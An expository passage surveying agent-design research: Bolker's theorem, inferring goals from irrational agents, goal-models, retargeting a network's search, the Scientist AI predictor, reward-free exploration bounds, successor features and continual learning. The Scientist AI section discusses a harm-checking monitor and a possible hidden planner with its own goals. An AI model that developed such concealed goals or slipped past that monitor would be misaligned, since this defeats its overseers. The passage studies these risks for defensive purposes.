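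Because the agent no longer ranks arbitrary gambles, an observer has less to go on. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out Bolker's theorem on how much freedom this leaves. If a proposition that is certain to be true has value 0, anyone can replace the probabilities $P$ and values $U$ with

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,(1 + cU(A)), \qquad U'(A) = \frac{aU(A)}{1 + cU(A)}$$

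for any positive $a$, and any $c$ that keeps $1 + cU(A)$ above zero for every proposition. Let $A$ be "the parcel arrives today", with a probability of 0.5 and a value of 1, and let its failure to arrive have a value of −1. Setting $a = 1$ and $c = \tfrac12$ gives a second description of the same preferences:

| Proposition | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
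| Parcel arrives before noon | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Parcel arrives today ($A$) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Parcel arrives after noon | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| Parcel arrives or doesn't | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parcel doesn't arrive (not-$A$) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both descriptions rank the rows in the same order, and they rank all other propositions in the same order too, provided that none has an original value of −2 or below. But in one description, the robot thinks success and failure are equally likely and cares about them equally, while in the other, it expects to succeed, and failure is three times as bad for it as success is good.

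Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* explains the result with a picture in which each proposition is an arrow. The arrow's horizontal length is the proposition's probability and its vertical length is the probability times the value, so its slope is the value. Joining two mutually exclusive propositions with "or" adds their arrows. Rotating or skewing the whole picture changes the probabilities and values but, within limits, keeps the slopes in the same order.

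In Demski's main example, an agent must go left or right. In one possible world, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth −1. In the other, going left is worth −0.5 and going right is worth 0.5. All four combinations of choice and world are equally likely, so the agent's choice carries no information about which world it is in. The change used in the table would make the first world 67% likely if the agent goes left and 29% likely if it goes right. A commenter objects that an agent may know that its choice and the world are independent. In this example, independence is enough to restore a unique answer because it forces $c$ to be zero, but the agent's preferences don't reveal whether it believes the two are independent.

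Broome notes that uniqueness is also restored if the agent's values have no upper or lower limit, because $1 + cU(A)$ would then be negative for some proposition $A$ unless $c$ were zero. But Broome finds it unclear what such preferences would be like. A more practical solution is to ask the agent which of two events it thinks is more likely.

Watching the agent learn does not distinguish the two descriptions if the probabilities in both are updated by Bayes' rule, because they will still imply the same choices whatever the evidence. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines whether such alternatives describe different psychologies or the same psychology in different notation. For a robot, this can depend on its design. If it has a separate world model that predicts a 50% chance of delivery, the description that assigns 75% fits the robot's behaviour but misstates the model's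 prediction.

### Goals and irrationality

An agent's mistakes make its goals harder to infer. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent acts optimally or makes random errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. In the paper, the observer knows the environment's transition probabilities and the agent's complete policy, so watching the agent for longer would reveal nothing new. The observer has to divide the policy into a reward and a planner. The planner is everything that turns a reward into behaviour, including biases and false beliefs.

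Suppose the robot always takes the shortest route to its dock. At least four explanations fit:

- It wants to reach the dock and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the dock and always chooses the worst plan for doing so.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever the reward is.
- It gets a reward for each move that it actually makes, and takes whichever move pays most immediately.

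Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, since a planner can simply ignore the reward.

Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't pick out one that people would find reasonable. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Every explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy. The third and fourth contain little else, so they are among the shortest. The second is about as short as the first, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs. A reasonable explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones. For a human, it would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument that reasonable explanations are longer is informal, but the rest holds in any programming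 language that can express operations such as "reverse the sign" briefly.

Testing an agent somewhere new can help separate its goals from its knowledge only if the observer assumes that it is competent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts an experiment with an agent that learned to collect a coin at the end of a video-game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. This most naturally suggests that the agent had learned to want to reach the end, but it might instead want the coin and plan badly whenever the coin is somewhere else.

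Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. For the robot, two may be enough, though neither comes from watching it. The first is that its moves usually serve its goal, which rules out that it is trying to avoid the dock. Adding the second, that it gets its reward for reaching one particular room, rules out the other two odd explanations and leaves the dock as the only plausible goal.

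### Preferences as predictions

Some researchers do not treat the division between beliefs and goals as fundamental. In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of *active inference*, an agent's preferences are predictions about what it will observe, and the agent acts to make them come true.

Suppose the robot "expects" to find its battery charged with probability 0.9 and flat with probability 0.1. It scores each plan by the average logarithm of these probabilities. A route with an 80% chance of leaving the battery charged scores $0.8 \ln 0.9 + 0.2 \ln 0.1 = -0.54$, and a route with a 50% chance scores −1.20, so the robot takes the first route. In the full theory, plans also score higher for the information they would bring.

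This puts beliefs and preferences into the same mathematical form, but the robot still has to treat them differently. When it finds its battery flat, it should revise its forecast for the route. If it revised its preference the same way, it would come to "expect" a flat battery and stop charging. Standard active-inference models therefore store the preferred observations separately from the transition probabilities. One can also turn any utility function $U$ into such a preference by making each outcome's probability proportional to $e^U$.

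Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) explores the idea that beliefs and goals are the same type of thing. A *goal-model* resembles a world model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, partly because it is unclear what a world model is. Whereas a utility function scores every possible world, usually by a few simple features, a goal-model describes one ideal in detail, including how its parts fit together. For example, an architect may know exactly what a great cathedral should look like without being able to say how much worse each alternative would be. On this view, an agent moves towards its goal much as a rocket keeps correcting its course to a target, without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

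This works best when the agent is already close to its goal. Ngo accepts that a student who wants to run a large company must first choose between plans by how likely they are to succeed. The robot has the same problem when it must choose between a likely delivery to the wrong shelf and an unlikely delivery to the right one. Ngo thinks how the chances compare is the wrong question for a great architect, but a delivery robot can't avoid it.

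A comment on Ngo's post describes the *decision transformer*, a working system with no utility function. It learns to predict recorded behaviour, such as games of Atari. To make it act, a user specifies that the player will win and has it predict the player's next move. This works fairly well, but the system can mistake correlation for cause. If recorded robots used the lift only on days when the corridors were empty, many fast deliveries would include a lift ride, and the system might take the lift even when the stairs were quicker. It also doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to achieve the goal. So a predictor can behave like an agent with goals, but it still needs a model of what its actions cause.

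Goal-models may have an advantage when an agent discovers that something it values doesn't exist as it had imagined. Another reader suggests that the agent could repair the goal using the structure of its goal-model, which records why each part matters. A list of scores doesn't include this information. Engineers who want to use an agent's concepts as its goals face the same problem.

### Choosing a goal from what the agent has learned

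AI alignment researcher Seth Herd has proposed that engineers let a system learn about the world by any effective method, pause its training, and choose one of its learned concepts as its goal. Herd calls this *goals selected from learned knowledge* and contrasts it with using rewards to create the goal. By analogy, an alien taught the meaning of "kindness" through examples might learn the idea of charity instead. A mistake would be less likely if one could read the alien's mind and say "that!" whenever it thought of kindness.

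The engineers have to find both the concept and where the system stores its goal. Byrnes proposed a version for reinforcement learning agents in which they set the value estimator to respond to the chosen concept. If the agent is built on a language model, they can state the goal in words.

Wentworth's proposal to *retarget the search* applies to networks that have learned to plan during training. Engineers would have to find the network's search process, the input that sets its target, and the network's own representation of the goal they want. They could then redirect the search by changing only that input. However, a trained network may not contain a separate search process, and the experiments on modularity give little reason to expect one. Supporters reply that a capable planner has to set itself many sub-goals, so training should favour a search process that accepts new targets. This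 argument makes a reusable search process more likely, but it doesn't show that engineers could find it.

If the system keeps learning, its concepts may change. Suppose engineers choose the robot's concept of the storeroom as its goal, and the staff later move all the parcels to the workshop. The robot might then split the old concept into "the room by the dock room" and "the place where parcels are kept". A goal stored as a fixed copy of the old concept is now out of date, while one that follows the concept as it changes could end up meaning either of the new ones. Herd accepts that a concept's practical meaning changes when any part of the network keeps learning. Some supporters see this as an advantage, because a goal such as "what the user wants" would improve as the system came to understand the user better.

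The main objection is that a concept may fit familiar situations but fail in unusual ones, which a powerful planner could find. In response, Herd suggests choosing a less ambitious goal, such as following instructions and checking with people before taking important actions. People could then correct a misunderstanding before the system acts on it. This protects them only if the system understands that goal well enough to accept corrections.

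### Finding a person's values in the model

A related proposal infers the goal from the agent's model of a person. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) assumes an agent whose world model is separate from its search process, which engineers wrote by hand. The model learns only to predict observations. A program then looks in the model for one particular person, the operator, and infers the operator's policy and a utility function that the policy serves. The agent makes plans to maximise that function.

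This runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, so the proposal adds two assumptions: that the operator's utility function is fairly simple, and that the operator is fairly good at pursuing it. If $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for a utility function $U$, then

$$\text{weight of } U \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well by } U)}$$

To take invented numbers, suppose a reasonable function takes 10 bits to describe and one random policy in a thousand scores at least as well on it as the operator does. Its weight is then about 1. The reversed function may take 11 bits, but almost every random policy scores better on it than the operator does, so its weight is about 2,000 times smaller, and the second assumption has solved the problem of the reversed sign.

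A utility function that rewards the operator for doing exactly what the operator does is harder to exclude, because it makes the operator's behaviour perfect. If it takes 25 bits to describe and only one random policy in a billion matches the operator's, it gets a weight of about 30 and beats the reasonable function. According to the post, the formula should treat most mistakes as lapses in intelligence, not as strange desires, but with these numbers it may not. A footnote suggests giving less weight to functions under which the operator is nearly perfect, since people are intelligent but make mistakes. This is also a normative assumption, and someone would have to decide how much to reduce the weight.

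As the world model improves, the program can repeat the inference, so its estimate of the operator's values can improve too. But the utility function is defined over the model's internal states, so it no longer applies if learning changes what those states represent. The model's concepts might also be so unlike human ones that no person would endorse the simplest utility function expressed in them.

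The post's team lists several more objections. The program might mistake a chess computer or a thermostat for the operator, since these pursue simpler goals more reliably. People may not be close enough to maximising anything. The team replies that a good classifier could pick out the operator, and that experiments might show whether people are close enough to maximising something. But they say that nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in a neural network's world model. One reader asks why the mathematics is needed, since engineers who could identify preferences inside the model could look for the ones that become active when the agent talks to the operator.

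### A predictor with no goals

The Scientist AI is an attempt to build a world model with no goals of its own, which takes the separation of knowledge from goals further. LawZero, the non-profit developing it, bases the design on the principle that even very deep understanding can be separated from any preference about what happens. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed body of data. Training compares the system's probabilities with that data rather than with its choices, which avoids the ambiguity between 0.5 and 0.75 that arises in the Jeffrey-Bolker framework.

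The predictor must distinguish what is true from what people say. If a notice reads "The storeroom door is locked", the training data records that someone put up a notice with those words on a certain date. "The door is locked" becomes a separate, hidden variable. The predictor learns to use it because one fact can explain many records, such as the notice, a cleaner's complaint and a failed delivery. A user can then ask whether the door is locked and get an answer that doesn't just imitate what people would say. Bengio and colleagues state what converting the data this way must achieve but do not give a complete method for it.

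A system that learns to predict well could in principle learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues exclude the most direct way this could happen by never rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers. People who later observe those effects may add them to the data for a new training run, but may not use them to choose between versions of the predictor in the current one. If a robot has locked a door, that fact could still appear in the context of a question, so the predictor could take it into account before the next run. The next run may also change the predictor's concepts. Users would still ask questions in ordinary language, but the meaning of the words would depend on the new data as well as the old. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network might also have beliefs that it can't put into words.

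Separate code uses the predictor's answers and checks them for safety. It asks the predictor how much releasing an answer would increase the risk of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A dangerous predictor would therefore have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. The main theorem states that

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R$$

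where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses, and $C$ limits how much training can increase that share. If one in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million.

The bound is useful only if $R$ and $C$ are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training gives no reward for causing harm. Training might still produce a hidden planner with its own goals, but they argue that such a planner would either show up in the system's explanations or need the same rare pattern of errors. This is plausible, but it depends on how neural networks learn. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the team has proposed experiments to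 test the assumptions.

The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that engineers build on top of the predictor. To fetch a parcel, the system would need a goal and a planner, which would make it a factored agent with an unusually careful world model. According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio that April, Bengio believes newer research can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter because other AI systems are advancing fast.

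## Learning about a world before the goal is known

An agent that must serve arbitrary goals may have to explore before anyone tells it the goals. Suppose the four-room robot arrives a month before the staff who will give it errands. It can spend the month trying doors, but it can't know which ones will matter. Theorists have calculated how much more experience it needs than a robot that knows its errand from the start. Other researchers have looked for something the robot could store, other than a full model to use with a planner, that would make new errands easy.

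### Exploration without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent plays episodes of $H$ moves each and sees no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function worth at most 1 per move and has to compute a policy from its records alone. The policy is good enough if its expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

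Their algorithm has four steps:

1. The agent learns to reach every state. For each room and each time step, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that room at that moment and trains on it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. On arrival it picks a door at random, so that no door goes untried.
2. It draws policies at random from this collection, follows them for many episodes and records every move.
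3. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If it tried the sticking door 200 times and got through 140 times, its estimate is 0.7.
4. When a reward arrives, a planner computes a policy from these estimates. Each further reward costs more computation but no more exploration.

Single-task policy learning is therefore a tool for building the world model here, since the first step consists of nothing else.

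Some states are so hard to reach that the agent could never collect enough data about them. With $S$ states, the agent can ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it with probability below $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, and a mistake in one of them loses at most $H$ in reward, so the expected loss is below $SH \times \delta \times H = \varepsilon/2$. This reasoning depends on the limit on rewards, because without it a room that the robot can hardly ever reach could hold something a million times more valuable than a parcel, and the robot would have ignored the most important room.

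### Where the extra cost comes from

Jin and colleagues prove that any algorithm with this guarantee needs on the order of $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions. An agent that knows its one reward from the start needs on the order of $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$. In a building with 100 rooms, preparing for every goal therefore takes about 100 times as much exploration as preparing for one. A robot that explored again for each errand would reach the same total after about 100 errands.

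The extra factor comes from the number of places an action can lead to. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of 100 floors, all equally likely, and the robot has to estimate its chance of finding a parcel. If the staff have already put parcels on 50 floors, 1,600 rides are enough for a typical error of 0.01. The robot only has to count how often it finds a parcel, so the number of floors makes no difference.

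Suppose someone reads the robot's estimates first and puts parcels on exactly the floors whose probabilities it has overestimated. The small errors are then all overestimates, so they add up. After 1,600 rides the typical total error is about 0.1, and the robot needs about 160,000 rides to reduce it to 0.01. A guarantee for every possible reward has to cover this case, so the robot must learn the whole distribution of floors rather than the single average that a known reward requires.

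The proof uses a similar building. Corridors that the agent already knows lead to about $S$ rooms, each with $A$ lifts whose probabilities it doesn't know. If there is a reward for visiting one of these rooms, the agent has to go there to collect it, and how much it then earns from rewards on the floors depends on how well it knows that room's lifts. Each lift takes about $S/\varepsilon^2$ rides to learn, so learning them all takes about $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ rides. The rewards continue for the rest of the episode, so small errors lose the agent more reward, which adds the factor of $H^2$.

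The bound rises if transition probabilities can differ from one step of an episode to the next. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that the agent then needs on the order of $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the paper's construction, the agent can wait at the entrance before setting out, and each lift's behaviour depends on when the agent arrives, so the agent has to learn every lift about $H$ times. An algorithm from 2021 already achieved this rate, so for worlds small enough to list in a table, the number of episodes needed is known up to logarithmic factors.

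### Goals that someone has fixed in advance

Few robots have an adversary who searches their floor plan for mistakes. In the lift example, 1,600 rides were enough once the staff had placed the parcels, and would have been enough even if the staff had kept the locations secret. In this setting, which researchers call *reward-agnostic exploration*, the agent doesn't know the rewards while it explores, but they come from a limited set.

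Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) show in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that preparing for $N$ such rewards multiplies the exploration needed by only about $\log N$, and that no algorithm can avoid this factor. The logarithm also helps explain why preparing for every possible reward takes more exploration. There are $2^{100}$ ways to put parcels on some of 100 floors, and the natural logarithm of that number is 69, so allowing all of them brings back a factor of roughly $S$.

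Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, find the best possible rate, $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. An agent that knows its single reward can do no better when transition probabilities vary by step. The result has three conditions:

- The number of reward functions is at most polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$.
- The reward functions do not depend on the data the agent collects.
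- The required accuracy $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

The last condition is very strict, because the full bound has a second term, $S^4A^4H^6/\varepsilon$, which matters less than the first only when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 moves, and leaving out constants and logarithms, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about $2 \times 10^{-11}$, when the total reward can be as high as 10. Ridel and Cohen shrink this term to $S^2AH^4/\varepsilon$, which raises the threshold to 0.001. Earlier algorithms repeatedly trained the agent on new invented rewards and had to relearn the transitions each time. Ridel and Cohen train the agent once, on a reward for each move that falls as the agent makes that move more often, so the agent always favours the moves it has tried least.

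In practice, rewards could easily fail to be independent of the data. If the staff choose errands after studying the robot's floor plan, they may pick a route that looks attractive only because the plan is wrong. Exploring with fewer rides also produces a worse model. After 1,600 rides, the robot's estimate for any one floor is typically wrong by about a fifth, even though its estimate for the agreed set of floors is accurate. Like a value-equivalent model, the robot's model is reliable for the goals it was built for. The shorter exploration is therefore enough for a long list of goals chosen independently of the data, but it does not meet the requirement if "arbitrary" includes goals that people think of after seeing what the agent has learned.

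### Worlds that a few features describe

Most real environments have too many states to learn one by one. In a *linear environment*, each action in each state has a list of $d$ known features, and every transition probability and reward is a weighted sum of those features. The robot can therefore learn something about similar lifts by riding one.

In this setting the gap can disappear. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that prepares for every linear reward in about $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and proves that even a single known reward can require $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Both figures grow with $d^2$, but they differ by a factor of $H^3$, which Wagenmaker and colleagues think better proofs would remove.

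The gap closes because, in the hardest linear environments, learning for one goal takes as much exploration as learning for all of them. An ordinary table of states is also a linear environment, with $SA$ features, so $d^2$ is $S^2A^2$, which is more than the $S^2A$ that reward-free exploration of a table requires. The linear approach needs less exploration only when there are few features. If 20 features describe a building with a million rooms, the exploration needed scales with $20^2 = 400$ rather than with the number of rooms.

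The features must also be of the right type. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, examine features that can express the value of every action under the best policy but not necessarily the transition probabilities. An agent that explores with these features before it knows the reward may need exponentially many episodes, even in a deterministic world, where an agent that knows its reward needs only polynomially many. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features might have to encode information about the model. This supports the requirement in a different way from the theorem on many goals, because a description of the world in terms of values can be efficient for a known goal but nearly useless for exploring before the goal is known.

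### Successor features

Once the agent has explored and built a model, it still has to plan for each new goal. It can do part of this planning in advance by storing predictions about its own behaviour.

The simplest such prediction is a *general value function*, which works like an ordinary value function but predicts the total of any signal the agent can measure, such as the number of times the robot will bump into something on its way to the dock. Horde, a system Richard Sutton and colleagues described in 2011, learned many of these predictions in parallel from a robot's sensors. Each general value function predicts one signal under one policy, so it doesn't help with a goal that depends on a signal nobody chose to predict, and it doesn't show whether the robot would do better by behaving differently.

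Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, organise such predictions so that an agent can recombine them. They describe each move by a list of features $\phi$ and write the reward as a weighted sum, $r = \phi \cdot w$. The features record what happened, and the weights $w$ set what it is worth. The value of an action is then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

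where the *successor features* $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Each entry of $\psi$ is a general value function with a feature in place of the reward. When the goal changes, the agent replaces $w$ and multiplies again.

Suppose the robot has two features, one for entering the dock room and one for entering the storeroom. It has learned two policies that circle the building in opposite directions. The table covers the first two moves from the lobby, with a discount factor of 0.9. The weights (1, 0) give a reward of 1 for reaching the charger in the dock room. The weights (−1, 2) give a reward of 2 for reaching the parcel in the storeroom and a penalty of 1 for crossing the dock room while its floor is wet.

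| Policy | $\psi$, dock room | $\psi$, storeroom | Value for $w = (1, 0)$ | Value for $w = (-1, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the dock room | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Through the workshop | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |

The robot should use the dock-room door to charge and the workshop door to fetch the parcel, and it can work this out without making another trip. Barreto and colleagues compare changes of goal like this to a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods go up and down.

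When the agent has stored several policies, it computes the value of every action under each policy and takes the action with the highest value. It repeats this in every state, so it can switch between policies. Barreto and colleagues prove that the agent will do at least as well as the best stored policy. If the stored values are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 for errors of up to 0.01 and a discount of 0.9.

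Like a vector reward, successor features fully cover only the items on their list and weighted sums of them. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves that the agent can still have performance guarantees for some other rewards. The stored policies are also a limit, because if a goal requires two moves in a row that none of them would make, the robot may compute a value of zero for every action and have no basis for choosing one. Like the successor representation, successor features are hard to correct when someone locks a door.

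### One representation for every reward

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, try to avoid choosing features or policies by hand. Their agent learns a *forward-backward representation*, which consists of two functions that each output a list of $d$ numbers. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ represents where the agent will go from a given state and action if it follows policy $\pi_z$. The backward function $B(s',a')$ represents how the agent can get to a given state and action. Training adjusts both functions so that the dot product $F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s',a')$ matches the discounted time the agent will spend at $(s',a')$, relative to how often $(s',a')$ appears in the training data. Training requires records of moves but no rewards.

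When someone specifies a reward, the agent goes through its records, multiplies each $B(s,a)$ by the reward $r(s,a)$, and takes the average:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}[\,r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\,]$$

Under policy $\pi_{z_r}$, the value of an action for this reward is the time the agent will spend in each place multiplied by the reward there, summed over all places, which equals $F(s,a,z_r) \cdot z_r$. The policy $\pi_z$ always takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$. So when $z = z_r$, it always takes the best action according to its own values. Any policy that does this in every state is optimal, so the agent never has to search through plans.

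In the game Ms. Pac-Man, the best version of this agent reached positions across the maze about as reliably as an agent trained specifically to reach them. It could also avoid forbidden positions or go to the nearer of two targets, although nobody had specified these tasks in training.

On the information reading, an exact forward-backward representation contains a world model, as the theorem on many goals would lead one to expect. For a fixed policy, let $M$ be the table of expected discounted time spent at each state-action pair from each starting pair, and let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities that one pair leads directly to another. Then $M = I + \gamma P_\pi M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so anyone with $M$ can compute $P_\pi = (I - M^{-1})/\gamma$ and from it the transition probabilities. On the component reading, the agent has no world model, because no part of it predicts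 the next state.

Practical versions are approximate. The agent has to summarise every reward in $d$ numbers, and it treats any reward that is uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. It also blurs fine detail. In a small four-room maze, an agent with $d = 25$ often stopped next to its goal instead of reaching it. Touati and Ollivier add that their method doesn't solve the exploration problem, so it may fail for goals in places missing from the data.

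*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs $d$ to be at least $SA$. In a world with ten states and four actions, $z$ would need 40 numbers, as many as it takes to write down the reward for every state and action. With continuous states, it would need infinitely many. If $d$ is less than $SA$, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values.

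They also found that training may never converge, because $F$ depends on the policies and the policies depend on $F$. In a world with three states and three actions, the standard method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler version learns $F$ only for the policy that collected the data and improves on that policy once for each new reward. In the same world, it learned its own target almost perfectly. On ten groups of simulated control tasks, it scored higher than the standard method on eight, though several differences were small. The largest gain was for a four-legged robot, whose score rose from 246 to 645. On a cube-moving task, the two versions scored only 3 and 2, while HILP scored 30. One round of improvement is also not enough for goals whose best policy is very different from the behaviour in the data.

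Predicting one step ahead may work just as well for learning the features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains them by having a network predict its own next hidden state, with a penalty that stops the features from becoming too alike. Agents using these features were competitive with those that learned long-range predictions directly. If this holds more widely, a simple one-step world model could provide the features for policies that serve many goals.

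### New rewards for a humanoid robot

Researchers call a policy that can take new tasks in this way a *behavioral foundation model*. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) built one for a simulated human body. They report that when $d$ is limited and the data covers little of the world, forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about. They therefore added recordings of human movement and trained the agent to stay close to the recorded behavior. Their model, Meta Motivo, could follow new rewards without further training and was competitive with methods trained for each task.

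Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) did the same for a physical robot, the Unitree G1, in *BFM-Zero*. They trained the policy in simulation, using 40 recordings of human movement that each lasted several minutes, and varied masses, friction and sensor noise so that it would work on the real robot. An operator can then give the robot a reward function, a pose or a movement to copy. For a new reward function, a program uses it to score a sample of stored experience, computes $z_r$ and passes it to the policy, whose weights do not change.

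In simulation, the policy averaged a score of 222 per 500-step episode over a range of rewards. An idealised version that could sense the full state and faced no variation in physics averaged 299. The deployable policy scored 207 in a different simulator, so it kept most of its performance under a moderate change in physics. When the first attempt at a pose wasn't good enough, searching over $z$ improved it within a few episodes, again without retraining the network.

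This is good evidence that one policy can serve many rewards it was never trained on. But the range of goals is narrower than "any reward" suggests. BFM-Zero learns about a state made up of the robot's own height, pose, rotation and speed. A reward can be written for moving at a certain speed or holding a certain height, but not for fetching a parcel, because nothing in that state represents a parcel.

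## Keeping the world model up to date

BFM-Zero can take new goals with frozen weights only while the robot's body and surroundings behave much as they did in training. This may not hold for a robot that works in the same building for years, because people lock doors and move furniture.

### Why learning might never end

How quickly an agent notices a change depends on how it weighs old experience against new. Suppose the four-room robot has gone through the door between the dock room and the storeroom 1,000 times when someone locks it. If the robot averages over all its tries, it will need 1,000 failures before its estimated probability that the door will open falls to 0.5. If it instead moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, seven failures are enough. But this second method does worse at the sticking door, which opens on 70% of tries, because the estimate never settles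 and is typically wrong by about 0.1.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) gives a reason to keep learning even if nothing changes. The world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one to new experience. Suppose a building has ten floors with 40 doors each, and the doors always lead to the same places. A robot works on a different floor each week and can store where only 40 doors lead. It would have the right map for most of every week if it learned the new floor each Monday, but only one week in ten if it stopped learning after the first floor. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, say that a small agent in a big world has to take in, keep and discard the right information.

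More memory would solve this robot's problem, but no agent can have enough for the whole world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent inside its world must be smaller than the world, so it can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Bayesian reasoning is also difficult for such an agent, because the agent would have to start with many possible worlds and rule out those that its observations contradict, and it can't store even one of them in full.

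Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) express this idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger!*. Their environment can carry out any computation, and the same local rule governs every part of it. An example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is itself a pattern inside the environment. They prove that such an agent, whatever its size, is equivalent to one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states.

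Lewandowski and colleagues study agents that pursue *interactivity*, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. In practice, they measure how much continued learning reduces prediction errors compared with stopping. Any agent that stops learning is suboptimal in this setting, but that conclusion depends heavily on the objective, because an agent that stops learning gains nothing by this measure. It doesn't follow that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as delivering parcels, must keep learning for ever.

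The big world hypothesis also depends on the premise that the details an agent lacks the capacity to model matter to its goals. Otherwise, limited capacity wouldn't force the agent to keep learning. For example, a robot can reach every room using a floor plan that leaves out almost everything else about the building. The missing details are more likely to matter as the agent's goals become more varied.

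### A definition of continual reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually aims to find the best policy, after which learning can stop. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a class of problems in which the best agents never stop learning.

They treat an agent $\lambda$ as a function that takes its history $h$, everything it has done and observed, and gives a probability for each action. To say when such an agent is learning, they choose a set of behaviours called a *basis*, $\Lambda_B$. For the robot, the basis could contain every list that names one door to take in each room. A learning rule $\sigma$ picks a member of the basis for each history. The basis *generates* the agent if some learning rule reproduces the agent's behaviour in every history that can occur:

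$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

The agent sometimes *reaches* the basis if there is a history after which it behaves like one member for ever:

$$\exists h\;\; \exists \lambda_B \in \Lambda_B\;\; \forall h' : \quad \lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh')$$

Here $hh'$ is the history $h$ followed by any possible continuation $h'$. A *continual learning agent* is one that the basis generates but that never reaches it. Given an environment $e$, a measure of performance $v$ and a set $\Lambda$ of available agents, the problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if

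$$\forall \lambda^* \in \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda, e) : \quad \lambda^* \text{ never reaches } \Lambda_B$$

If people keep locking and unlocking the door, the best robot keeps switching between a list with the direct route and a list with the detour, so the problem qualifies. If someone locks the door permanently, the best robot can settle on the detour, so the problem doesn't qualify, even though the robot had to learn something after deployment.

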